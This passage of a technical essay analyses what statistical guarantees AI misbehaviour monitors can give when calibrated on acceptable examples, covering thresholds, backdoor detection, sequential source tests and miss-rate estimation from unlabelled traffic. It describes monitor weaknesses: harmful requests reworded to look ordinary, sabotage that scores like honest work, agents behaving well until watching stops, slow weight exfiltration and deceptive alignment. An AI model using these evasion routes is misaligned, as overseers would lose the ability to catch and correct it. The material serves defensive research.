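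The operator can keep each customer's transcripts together when dividing data between fitting and calibration, so that the calibration set shows how the score behaves on customers whose data was not used to fit it. If the limit has to hold for new customers, the operator could also calibrate on one randomly chosen transcript per customer. This discards data, but the sample size then doesn't overstate the number of independent observations.

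Similar cases also make alarms arrive in bursts. A customer who starts an unusual but harmless project may set off 300 alarms in an afternoon. The monthly average rate might still be within the limit, but the company's reviewers, who can read 250 transcripts a day, would fall behind. Grouping alarms by customer or project before review helps.

### Checking the threshold and recalibrating

Before deployment, the operator should test the threshold on acceptable cases from a later period than the calibration set, since a random split of old data can't reveal changes over time. With a 1% limit and 2,000 later cases, about 20 alarms would be normal. Chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests, so a count that high would probably mean that the traffic has changed or the calibration cases weren't independent. The count is worth repeating for each large customer, language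 and type of task.

The overall alarm rate is easy to track after deployment, but a rise could mean more false alarms or more misbehaviour, so someone has to read a sample of the alarms to find out which. If the rate is far below the limit, such as 0.2% of traffic for a monitor with a 1% limit, the calibration set may contain hidden misbehaviour, and reviewers should check its highest-scoring examples.

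The operator should recalibrate after any of these changes, even if the alarm rate hasn't moved: a new version of the AI system, new tools or instructions for it, a new group of customers, or a change to the monitor's score. If only the score has changed, the operator can rescore the old calibration examples, provided they weren't used to fit the new score. If the AI system has changed, its acceptable behaviour may look different, so the operator needs new examples and has to establish again that they are acceptable.

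This makes it risky to recalibrate automatically on recent traffic. Suppose a monitor resets its threshold every week to flag the top 1% of the previous week's transcripts. If a new model starts misbehaving in 10% of its transcripts, the alarm rate soon returns to 1%, and the monitor then misses at least 90% of the misbehaviour. People should review the alarms from the new traffic before any of it enters the calibration set.

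When recalibration raises the threshold, the monitor catches fewer cases of misbehaviour, or at best as many, and the company can't use the calibration set to estimate how many more it misses. If alarms at the old threshold have risen from 200 to 400 a day, the company can instead keep that threshold and hire more reviewers.

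## Assumptions that do give a bound on misses

Examples of acceptable behaviour are consistent with any distribution of misbehaviour, so an upper bound on the miss rate b has to come from an assumption. An assumption about how common misbehaviour is helps only if the operator also has unlabelled deployment traffic. Other assumptions concern the shape of the acceptable region, its distance from misbehaviour, how a hidden trigger arose, or how many times the monitor sees the same source. The bound may not hold if its assumption is false, so an operator should know what evidence could show that.

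### Acceptable behaviour fills a region of known shape

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. For each payment, a monitor records the amount, the number of days before the due date, and how long the company has dealt with the supplier. Assume that a payment is acceptable exactly when each of these quantities lies between a lower and an upper limit, and that nobody knows the limits. The acceptable payments then fill a box on a graph with three axes.

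The monitor can flag everything outside the smallest box that contains all the acceptable examples, which means setting each limit at the lowest or highest value seen so far. The true box also contains all the examples, so the smallest box lies inside it. Misbehaviour lies outside the true box, so the monitor flags all of it and b is zero, however few examples there are.

Too few examples lead to false alarms instead. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), work out how many are enough, using the example of learning what "medium build" means from men's heights and weights. For the invoice monitor, with a limit L on false alarms, the argument runs as follows:

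1. Along each of the six faces of the true box, mark off a slab just thick enough to hold a share L/6 of acceptable payments.
2. If every slab contains at least one example, the smallest box reaches into all six. Any acceptable payment outside the smallest box is then in one of the slabs, so the false-alarm rate is at most L.
3. The chance that n examples all fall outside a given slab is (1 − L/6)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−nL/6). The chance that at least one of the six slabs stays empty is therefore less than 6 × exp(−nL/6).

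With d quantities instead of three, there are 2d faces. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (2d/L) ln(2d/δ)

For three quantities, a 1% limit and δ = 5%, this is about 2,900 examples. If the quantities have only upper limits, there are only three faces, so about 1,200 examples are enough. *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, by Auer and Ortner, proves a bound that grows more slowly with the number of quantities. For 100 quantities, it reduces the number of examples needed from about 166,000 to about 55,000.

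An operator can measure the box's false-alarm rate directly on fresh acceptable examples, without relying on these formulas. If the rate is too high, the operator can lower it by collecting more examples and refitting the box. Moving the limits outwards by hand would void the guarantee on misses.

### Which shapes work

Boxes work because the overlap of two boxes is also a box. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, call a family of regions with this property intersection-closed. They call the smallest-region method the Closure algorithm and credit it to B. K. Natarajan. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, considered a learner that sees only acceptable examples and must choose a region from the family that never extends beyond the true one. He proved that a reasonable number of examples is enough if and only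 if the family is intersection-closed and doesn't contain too many different regions.

Suppose instead that the family is not intersection-closed. For example, acceptable payments might fall in two separate ranges, small and large, with a gap whose location nobody knows. For any amount not among the examples, some pair of ranges contains every example but leaves that amount out. A monitor that must never miss misbehaviour therefore has to flag every amount it hasn't seen before. This makes the guarantee useless, even though two ranges are hardly more complicated than one. Helmbold and colleagues note that any family can be enlarged until it is intersection-closed, but its VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is, may become much larger. Here it rises from 4 to infinity.

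A family can be too flexible even when it is intersection-closed. The smallest convex region that contains the examples never extends beyond a convex acceptable region. But Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc with almost all of its acceptable cases on the edge. Connecting any finite number of them forms a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the monitor still flags nearly every new acceptable case.

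### Evidence against the box

Acceptable examples can never contradict the assumption of a box, because any set of points fits inside some box, but they can make it look doubtful. Suppose the examples include $40,000 payments to long-standing suppliers and $200 payments to new suppliers, but no large payments to new suppliers. The smallest box containing these examples also accepts a $40,000 payment to a supplier the company added yesterday, which is what a common kind of invoice fraud looks like.

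Operators can look for empty corners like this one and decide whether they would accept a case there. If not, they can flag the corner and add few false alarms. When none of 3,000 fresh acceptable examples falls in the corner, operators can be 95% confident that flagging it raises the false-alarm rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A single confirmed case of misbehaviour inside the box refutes the assumption. Mislabelled examples are also a danger, because one fraudulent payment of $400,000 among the supposedly acceptable examples raises the upper limit to $400,000 for everyone. The thresholds discussed earlier are less fragile, since a few hidden cases of misbehaviour among 10,000 examples move them only slightly.

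### Permission lists

A list of the actions an agent may take is also a region of this kind, because the actions shared by two lists form a list themselves. The smallest list consistent with the examples consists of the actions seen in acceptable work. If misbehaviour always involves an action that no acceptable run would use, a monitor that flags unlisted actions never misses it.

Suppose there are 200 possible actions, such as particular commands or destinations, and the operator has 10,000 independent examples of acceptable ones. A list of the actions in those examples will omit, on average, at most 0.74% of future acceptable actions, however often each action occurs. That may still be too many if the agent acts often. A run of 50 acceptable actions could contain an average of 0.37 unlisted ones, so a large share of acceptable runs could raise an alarm.

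The assumption fails when harm comes from a combination of ordinary actions. An agent may have good reason to read payroll files for one task and to email outside addresses for another. A list of single actions permits both, so it also permits emailing the payroll to a stranger. The operator could list pairs of consecutive actions instead, but 200 actions make 40,000 ordered pairs. Keeping the same limit on false alarms would then take about 2 million examples, and a leak spread over three steps could still go undetected.

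An advantage of permission lists is that a reviewer can read 200 entries and consider what an agent could do with each, which is impossible for a region in the space of a model's activations. The assumption is most plausible for agents with few tools and narrow jobs, where reviewers can rule out harm from any combination of listed actions.

### A gap separates misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour

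Garov and Chaudhuri give a general recipe, of which the smallest box is an instance. The monitor accepts only the cases that are not misbehaviour under any pair of P0 and P1 that satisfies the assumption and could have produced the examples. If the assumption is true, the monitor never accepts misbehaviour.

The gap assumption is that misbehaviour always lies more than a distance t from every acceptable case. If the score is the distance from the nearest acceptable example, the monitor flags all misbehaviour at any threshold T no higher than t, so b = 0. If the assumption holds for all but a share q of misbehaviour, b is at most q.

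The threshold also has to meet the false-alarm limit. Suppose a separate calibration set gives T = 0.8 as the lowest threshold that meets a 1% limit. If t is at least 0.8, the operator gets both guarantees. If t is only 0.5, the operator has to choose between them, because a threshold of 0.8 may miss misbehaviour and one of 0.5 flags too many acceptable cases. The operator can therefore use acceptable data to work out how wide the gap would have to be, and then ask experts whether a gap that wide is believable.

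One can also make a milder assumption about typical scores. Suppose the average score of misbehaviour is at least k standard deviations above the threshold, where the standard deviation is that of the misbehaviour scores. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then gives

b ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

If the threshold is three standard deviations below the mean score for misbehaviour, at most 10% of misbehaviour gets through, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.13% would get through. The bound depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If 99% of misbehaviour scored 0 and the rest scored 1,000, the mean would be 10, but a monitor with a threshold of 5 would miss 99% of misbehaviour.

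Acceptable examples cannot show whether t is correct, because the 10,000 nearest-neighbour distances in a calibration set would be the same whether the closest misbehaviour was 0.8 away or 0.08. Testing the assumption requires examples of misbehaviour, and a single one closer than t refutes it. Testers can search for one by rewording a harmful request step by step to sound more ordinary, recording its distance each time. Karne's indirect requests suggest that this search would often succeed for monitors that read text. A failed search is weaker evidence, because a better search might have found a closer case.

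The assumption is easier to defend when misbehaviour can't succeed without a large, measurable effect. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the company's agents normally send less than 1 gigabyte a day out of its network. Anyone who copies out the weights within 30 days has to send at least 33 gigabytes on some day, or more than 3 if they can compress the weights to a tenth of their size. A monitor that flags every day above 1 gigabyte would catch any such theft. It could still miss a thief who took 100 days to send the compressed copy, or one who used a connection that the monitor doesn't measure. Engineers can investigate these specific weaknesses.

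### The hidden trigger is random

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who has never seen the backdoor at work can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender, in which models answer each input with yes or no:

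1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal model from some known class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the class. It must give the opposite answer to the normal model on the trigger, but may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can inspect the whole model and try it on other inputs.

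The attacker knows the defender's method. Defence is possible because the attacker can't choose the trigger and doesn't know it when choosing the normal model. For example, suppose every model in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, it could pick a normal model that outputs yes on the trigger and a backdoored model that outputs yes on some other random input. Whether given the normal model or the backdoored one, the defender would see a model that outputs yes on one random input, along with an unrelated input on which it outputs no. The two cases would look identical, so the defender could only guess.

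With a random trigger, the defender can work out what a normal model would have answered. The defender tries the model on other inputs, few enough that the sample probably contains none of the altered answers. A learning algorithm then predicts the answer to the suspicious input from that sample. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the model's actual answer differs from the result.

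This method's guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, V. The false-alarm rate is at most about 10Vε and the miss rate at most about 20Vε. If V is 10 and the backdoor affects at most 1 input in 100,000, these limits are 0.1% and 0.2%. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these limits by more than a constant factor. If the class is very flexible, the attacker can change a function's output on the trigger alone, and the altered function is as normal a member of the class as the original. Large neural networks generally have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of parameters. If V is 10 billion, the same limits would require a backdoor that affects at most 1 input in 100 trillion.

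Decision trees allow a much simpler defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to reach an answer. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, each test checks one bit, and the normal tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a particular endpoint 20 tests deep, so at most 0.1% of random inputs go that deep. The defender flags any input that does.

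The defender can catch the trigger if the backdoor affects fewer than 1 in 1.1 trillion inputs (2⁻⁴⁰). The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both. If the two paths contained fewer than 40 questions in total, such inputs would make up more than 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs, so at least one path must be 20 or more questions deep. The trigger is a random input to the normal tree, so the chance that its path there is that deep is at most 0.1%. Otherwise, its path in the backdoored tree must be that deep, and the defender catches it. The chance of missing the trigger is therefore at most 0.1%, as is the chance of a false alarm.

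The defender here looks at how the model reached its answer, as in mechanistic anomaly detection. Nobody has a comparable proof for language models, and the voting method takes an impractical amount of computation in general. There is also reason to doubt that such a proof exists for all programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a program so that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance, even when it can examine the whole program.

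### When a trigger might be random

Suppose a contractor maintains a model that approves loans, and a randomly chosen applicant bribes the contractor for approval. This is close to the game, because the contractor has to build a backdoor for that application as it stands, without changing many other decisions. If the contractor can instead tell the applicant to ask for exactly $41,317, the contractor is choosing the trigger and the theorem no longer applies.

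Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it sees signs of being in training and badly otherwise. They say the comparison is weakest in assuming a random trigger. If bad behaviour emerged from training, its trigger would depend on the training data and the model's design, and could be a sign that nobody is checking. They also find a defence based on learning unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process created the problem. However, the developer has records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game does not.

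Backdoors that investigators find can provide evidence against randomness. If the triggers all concern the date, the absence of a supervisor or access to money, they are not random draws from ordinary inputs. An operator can partly test the limit ε by running the model on a large sample of inputs, but must know the right answers to recognise the altered ones.

### The monitor sees the same source many times

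A monitor that is nearly useless on single cases can still identify a bad source, such as one version of a model or one customer's agent. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of cases from acceptable sources and 3% of cases from a source whose cases are all bad. It misses 97% of the bad source's cases, but in 1,000 cases it flags an average of 30 from the bad source, compared with 10 from an acceptable one. If the operator raises an alarm about any source with at least 18 flags, and the cases are independent, an acceptable source has a 1.4% chance of triggering the alarm and the bad source has a 0.7% chance of not triggering it.

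The figure of 18 comes from the acceptable flag rate alone. The chance of missing a bad source depends on how far its own flag rate differs:

| Flag rate of the misbehaving source | Chance of fewer than 18 flags in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6% |
| 1.5% | 75% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 3% | 0.7% |

The bound therefore holds if misbehaving sources have a flag rate of at least 3%. More cases allow a weaker assumption, since with about 11,000 per source the operator could separate a flag rate of 1% from one of 1.5% with a 1% chance of error in each direction.

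Counting flags discards most of the information in the scores. A source might produce more middling scores than usual without ever reaching the threshold. In 1965 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a test that looks for any change in how often each of several outcomes occurs. Grootveld, Chen and Gandikota (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems*, give a simpler proof that it works. For a monitor, the outcomes could be ten bands of scores. The operator compares the observed share of cases in each band, q̂ᵢ, with the known share for acceptable sources, pᵢ, by computing

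D = Σ q̂ᵢ log₂(q̂ᵢ / pᵢ)

This is the relative entropy. It is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. With m possible outcomes, n cases and a limit α on the chance of a false alarm, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds

(m log₂(n + 1) + log₂(1/α)) / n

The threshold uses no information about misbehaviour. Even so, for any source whose distribution differs from the acceptable one, the chance of a miss eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of cases, at the same rate as for the best test designed with full knowledge of that source. If the monitor flags 1% of cases from the acceptable source and 3% from the other, the chance of a miss eventually halves with about every 75 additional cases.

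This generality makes misses more likely when data are limited. Suppose there are only two outcomes, flagged and not flagged, and α = 1%. After 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's test with this threshold needs 35 flags to raise an alarm, so it misses the 3% source about 80% of the time. After 3,000 cases, it needs 72 flags and misses the source only about 2% of the time. With 3,000 cases it would also raise an alarm at two flags or fewer, because a source that is flagged unusually rarely also differs from an acceptable one.

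### Raising the alarm as soon as possible

If a source is obviously bad after 200 cases, operators would rather not wait for 1,000. But testing again after every case gives an acceptable source many chances to trigger a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a solution in which the monitor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the source is acceptable. If the source is acceptable, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the monitor's balance is unlikely ever to grow large.

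For flag rates of 1% and 3%, a $1 stake can be tripled after each flagged case and multiplied by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after each unflagged one. If the source is acceptable, with a flag rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. A series of fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. An operator who raises the alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm about a given acceptable source. If the flag rate is 3%, the stake tends to grow, and the alarm comes after about 400 cases on average.

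These bets suit a bad source with a flag rate near 3%. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c*, prove that a single test can cover every alternative. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and it eventually raises an alarm, with probability 1, about any source whose distribution differs from the acceptable one. The acceptable sources may differ among themselves, provided that their distributions form a suitably closed and bounded set, such as all flag rates from 0% to 2%. There is no fixed limit on how long the test takes to raise an alarm, and it may take longer when the difference is smaller.

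This is consistent with the earlier result that acceptable data alone can't bound misses, because the test assumes many independent cases from an unchanging source and evaluates the source as a whole. It doesn't raise the share of individual bad cases that the monitor flags.

### Where repetition helps

The method suits persistent faults that are hard to see in any one case. In Smith and colleagues' loan example, no single summary shows whether the model is biased, since some applicants deserve critical language. A monitor could score the tone of thousands of summaries and compare otherwise similar applicants of different nationalities. If the bias affects tone at all, this comparison will reveal it given enough summaries.

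The assumption commonly fails when acceptable sources vary more than the operator thinks, which leads the test to raise false alarms. A customer with unusual but harmless projects, for example, may have a flag rate of 2% indefinitely. The operator can check for this by running the test on many sources already known to be acceptable, but allowing for it increases misses. To keep the chance of a false alarm on a 2% source to about 1%, the operator would have to raise the alarm level from 18 flags in 1,000 to 31, and would then miss the 3% source about 55% of the time.

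Even a reliable alarm shows only that something has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many possible causes after deployment, including changes in users' prompts, the model, its tools and the refusal policy.

No test can reliably detect a source that misbehaves without changing the monitor's scores. Ram and Ramdas prove that if a source's distribution is the same as an acceptable one, a test with a false-alarm limit of α has at most an α probability of flagging it, however many cases it uses. This applies to an agent that replaces some of its honest work with sabotage that gets the same scores. Scoring the work in a different way might reveal the sabotage.

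Repetition also gives little protection against a single catastrophic act. Suppose an agent does 999 acceptable tasks and then one disastrous one. Even if the monitor were certain to flag the disaster, the expected number of flags would rise only from 10 to 11, and the alarm about the source would probably not go off. Even an agent that misbehaves from the start would complete about 400 tasks on average before the betting monitor raised an alarm, and the monitor has a 97% chance of missing the first of them. A source can also behave normally until its operators stop watching. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no test during the observation period can rule this out, although continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval permanently can limit the resulting harm.

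## Estimating misses from unlabelled deployment traffic

Deployment traffic can contain real misbehaviour even if nobody has found or labelled any of it. This makes it possible to distinguish the two companies described earlier, which had the same acceptable data but opposite miss rates. Suppose 5% of the transcripts at each company contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 1% of acceptable ones. The monitor flags 5.95% of traffic at the first company, where it catches all the misbehaviour, and 0.95% at the second, where it catches none. Anyone who knows that 5% of transcripts contain misbehaviour can work out the miss rate from the share of traffic flagged.

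### Finding the miss rate by subtraction

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, turn this idea into a method for setting thresholds. For a threshold T, let F0(T), F1(T) and Fm(T) be the shares of acceptable cases, misbehaviour and traffic that score at or below T and so pass the monitor. Traffic is a mixture of acceptable cases and misbehaviour, so

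Fm(T) = (1 − p)F0(T) + pF1(T)

F1(T) is the miss rate at that threshold. Rearranged:

b = [Fm(T) − (1 − p)F0(T)] / p

The operator can measure F0 on acceptable examples and Fm on traffic, but the prevalence p has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose 90% of acceptable cases and 86% of all traffic pass the monitor, and misbehaviour makes up 5% of traffic (p). Then the share of misbehaviour that passes is b = (0.86 − 0.95 × 0.90) / 0.05 = 10%. The alarms give the same result. The monitor flags 14% of traffic. False alarms account for 9.5 percentage points of this, so the other 4.5 must be misbehaviour. The monitor therefore catches 4.5 of the 5 percentage points of misbehaviour, or 90%, and misses 10%.

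If 87% of traffic passes instead of 86%, the estimated miss rate b rises from 10% to 30%, because dividing by 5% multiplies every error by 20. With 10,000 acceptable cases and 10,000 traffic cases, the 10% estimate has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 28%.

### Setting a threshold and counting the cases needed

The operator chooses a miss rate to aim for, q, and proceeds as follows:

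1. Fit a score to acceptable examples.
2. Score n other acceptable cases and n cases of unlabelled traffic.
3. At every score that occurs in either sample, estimate b with the formula above.
4. Set the threshold at the highest score where the estimate is at most q.

Step 4 takes the highest such score because a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting monitor misses at most q + ε of misbehaviour if

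n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − p)/p)²

The proof uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the sampling error in F0 and Fm at all thresholds at once. If each is wrong by at most e, the estimate of b is wrong by at most e(2 − p)/p. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/p².

The middle column of this table applies the theorem with ε = 5% and 95% confidence. The last column is for an operator who has already fixed a threshold and only wants to measure b at that threshold to within five points. It assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and a true miss rate of 10%, and uses the normal approximation.

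| Prevalence | Cases in each sample, by the theorem | Cases in each sample, one fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 35 million | 430,000 |
| 0.01% | 350 billion | 3.1 billion |

Measuring b at a fixed threshold requires far fewer cases, but the sample sizes in both columns become impractically large when misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's monitoring detected leaks of confidential information in fewer than 2 completions in a million. At a prevalence of 2 in a million, even the fixed-threshold calculation requires more than 7 trillion cases in each sample. The method is better suited to common problems, such as a robot that fails one task in ten or a coding agent that often games its tests.

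Traffic is usually easy to collect, but the acceptable sample has to be large too. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, derives the best way to divide a fixed total between the two samples, which is close to an even split when p is small. Even with unlimited traffic, the same kind of bound would require about 7 million acceptable cases at a prevalence of 1%, and somebody has to establish that they are acceptable. If the operator instead uses older traffic that contains as much misbehaviour as the new traffic, the two samples have the same distribution and the subtraction gives no information about misses.

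Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the traffic sample to raise p. Raising p from 1% to 10% would reduce the number of cases the theorem requires from 35 million to 315,000. A company might study only agents with access to customer records, if it has reason to think misbehaviour is more common among them. It would have to restrict the acceptable sample in the same way, and the resulting miss rate would apply only to those agents.

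### What happened in experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the answer. Acceptable cases had nine independent features with standard normal distributions. In the cases to be detected, three or four of the features were shifted upwards by three standard deviations. The score came from an isolation forest, which rates a case as more unusual the fewer random splits it takes to separate it from the other data. With a target of catching 98%, the average share caught over 100 runs was:

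| Prevalence | 100 cases per sample | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The shortfall is largest when p and n are small, because random error can push the estimated miss rate below the target at a threshold that is too high, and Step 4 then picks that threshold. The estimated curve can also fall below zero or decrease as the threshold rises, which is impossible for a real miss rate. Forcing the curve into a valid shape fixed the shortfall but made the monitor far less useful. At a prevalence of 1% with 10,000 cases, the share caught rose to 98.4%, but false alarms rose from 6.5% to 52%.

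The theorem is very conservative. In the same setting, it would require 6.4 million cases to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved with 10,000 cases.

The researchers then tested the method on six standard datasets, including satellite images and handwritten digits, treating some classes as acceptable and the rest as new. They aimed to catch 95% of the new cases, and the method came very close to that target on the larger datasets. False-alarm rates across all six ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the dataset and the prevalence. When Liu and colleagues reran the experiments with somewhat different data for the 2022 version, the rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%.

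This spread results from fixing the miss rate first. The guarantee on misses holds however poor the score is, but a poor score makes the monitor flag a lot of acceptable work. If the score were pure noise, the monitor would have to flag 95% of everything. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, but if it is too high, they can lower it only by improving the score or accepting a higher miss rate.

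### When the operator knows only an upper limit on prevalence

In the earlier example, 90% of acceptable cases and 86% of traffic passed the monitor. The same two figures are consistent with many miss rates:

| Prevalence | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 6% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% |

The miss rate rises with p, so an operator who is sure that p is at most 6% can conclude that b is at most 23%, apart from sampling error. Liu and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the operator uses an upper limit in place of p, provided that the score is "admissible", meaning that F0(T) ≥ Fm(T) at every threshold T. Equivalently, the monitor must flag at least as large a share of misbehaviour as of acceptable cases at every threshold. They expect most reasonable scores to meet this condition, but a score might fail it if intruders imitate the most typical users, as El-Yaniv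 and Nisenson feared. The condition involves only F0 and Fm, so the operator can check it on the two samples, to within sampling error.

An upper limit on p that is even slightly too high can cause many false alarms. Suppose a score separates misbehaviour from acceptable cases perfectly, p is 5%, and the operator uses an upper limit of 10%. The formula then treats an equal number of acceptable cases as if they were misbehaviour. To miss at most 5% of this combined group, the monitor has to flag at least 90% of all acceptable cases. With an upper limit of 6%, it has to flag at least 70%. The monitor can avoid these extra false alarms only if the limit is below about 5.26%.

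The experiments on real data showed the same problem, though less severely. Liu and colleagues overestimated p by 0.2 to 1 percentage points when its true value was 10%, 20% or 40%. The share of new cases caught rose by 1 to 5 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 33.6 points. In the 2022 version, the corresponding increases were 0.1 to 4.7 points and 0 to 24.6 points. These overestimates of p were small relative to its true value, but if an operator thinks that misbehaviour affects "somewhere between 0.1% and 1%" of traffic, the upper limit may be ten times too high. If it is, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 90% of misbehaviour.

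Liu and colleagues suggest that a limit could come from expert knowledge, earlier data or people inspecting a sample of the traffic. In their example, biologists who identify insects in freshwater samples may have a good idea of how many belong to species outside their catalogue, but few operators know as much about how often their agents deceive.

### Why traffic gives a lower limit on prevalence but no upper one

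Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show that the two samples do contain some information about p. Since misses can't be negative, Fm(T) is at least (1 − p)F0(T), and therefore

p ≥ 1 − Fm(T)/F0(T)

In the running example this gives p ≥ 1 − 0.86/0.90, or about 4.4%. To turn this figure into a confidence bound, the operator adds a margin for sampling error to the observed Fm and subtracts a margin from the observed F0. With margins that cover all thresholds at 95% confidence, the lower limit is about 1.2% for 10,000 cases in each sample and about 4.1% for a million in each.

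If the lower limit is above zero, the operator can conclude that the traffic contains something other than the known acceptable cases. A lower limit of zero doesn't show that there is no misbehaviour, because some misbehaviour may score exactly like acceptable work. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit on p can hold for all distributions unless there are only finitely many possible cases. Transcripts and activations are too varied for that exception to help.

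Even with perfect knowledge of the traffic and of P0, p may be impossible to determine. Suppose 10% of traffic is misbehaviour, and three-tenths of that misbehaviour is indistinguishable from acceptable work. The traffic then looks the same as if 7% were misbehaviour and the other 3% were acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues rule this out by assuming that P1 is a "proper novelty distribution", meaning that it can't be written as a mixture containing some share of P0. In practice, there must be some kind of acceptable case that misbehaviour almost never resembles. Under this assumption p is unique, and their estimate converges to it as both samples grow, though there is no general limit on how long that takes. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, a 2026 paper on the same estimation problem, calls this assumption irreducibility and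 looks for alternatives to it.

The assumption matters a great deal if the operator then estimates misses. In the example above, the estimate of p would be 7%, and the subtraction would give the miss rate for only the 70% of misbehaviour that is distinguishable. If that miss rate were 5% and the monitor had a 1% false-alarm rate, the true miss rate would be about 33%, because the monitor would miss 99% of the other misbehaviour.

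There is also a risk of circular reasoning. The 4.4% from the running example is the smallest possible value of p. If the operator uses it as the estimate of p in the formula, the miss rate at that threshold comes out as exactly zero, but only because choosing the smallest possible p assumes that the monitor misses nothing.

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators of p on artificial data with prevalences of 10%, 20% and 40%. Five tended to overestimate and two to underestimate, but these errors shrank as the samples grew. Another method, SPY, did not improve with larger samples. On the real datasets, it consistently overestimated p and caused many false alarms. Liu and colleagues recommend computing three of the better estimates and checking whether they agree. Their own estimator, one of the three, was among the best overall but seriously underestimated p on a forest-cover dataset when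 it used isolation-forest scores. An underestimate may cause the monitor to miss more than the operator intended. None of these tests involved a prevalence near 1 in 1,000.

### Using traffic to choose the score

Traffic can also help an operator find a better score, and for this p doesn't have to be known. If misbehaviour and acceptable cases have densities h1 and h0, and traffic has density hm, then

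hm/h0 = (1 − p) + p × h1/h0

As long as p is above zero, hm/h0 ranks cases in the same order as the ideal score, h1/h0. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose training a classifier to separate acceptable examples from unlabelled traffic while limiting its false-alarm rate. This turns the task into ordinary Neyman-Pearson classification with two labelled samples. Real traffic replaces the invented reference measure μ from the earlier discussion of scores.

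The resulting monitor can catch misbehaviour that looks ordinary case by case. Suppose 1% of acceptable transcripts update a certain configuration file, compared with 3% of traffic. No single update is suspicious, but acceptable work would account for only a third of the updates in traffic. A monitor for rare events would miss them. Zhang and colleagues' points on a diagonal line, which a score based on distance from the origin could not detect, would also stand out if enough of them appeared in traffic.

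The weakness is again the division by p. If the classifier flags less traffic than the best possible classifier with the same false-alarm rate, the whole shortfall may be misbehaviour. At a prevalence of 1%, a shortfall of half a percentage point of traffic could mean missing 50 percentage points more of the misbehaviour, which would be easy to overlook when measuring overall accuracy.

When p is zero, the classifier is given two samples of the same thing to separate, so it can do no better than chance. Its AUROC in Blanchard and colleagues' tests was close to 0.5. They suggest adding a small number of artificial cases, spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, to the traffic sample. If there is no misbehaviour, this becomes Steinwart and colleagues' method with a uniform μ, which flags whatever is rare in acceptable work. If there is plenty of misbehaviour, it outweighs the artificial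 cases. There must be enough artificial cases to help when p is zero, but not so many that they distort the result when it isn't.

### Flagging what the acceptable examples leave undecided

A monitor built from acceptable data alone can guarantee no misses for only certain families of regions, such as boxes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that unlabelled traffic allows a weaker guarantee for many more families.

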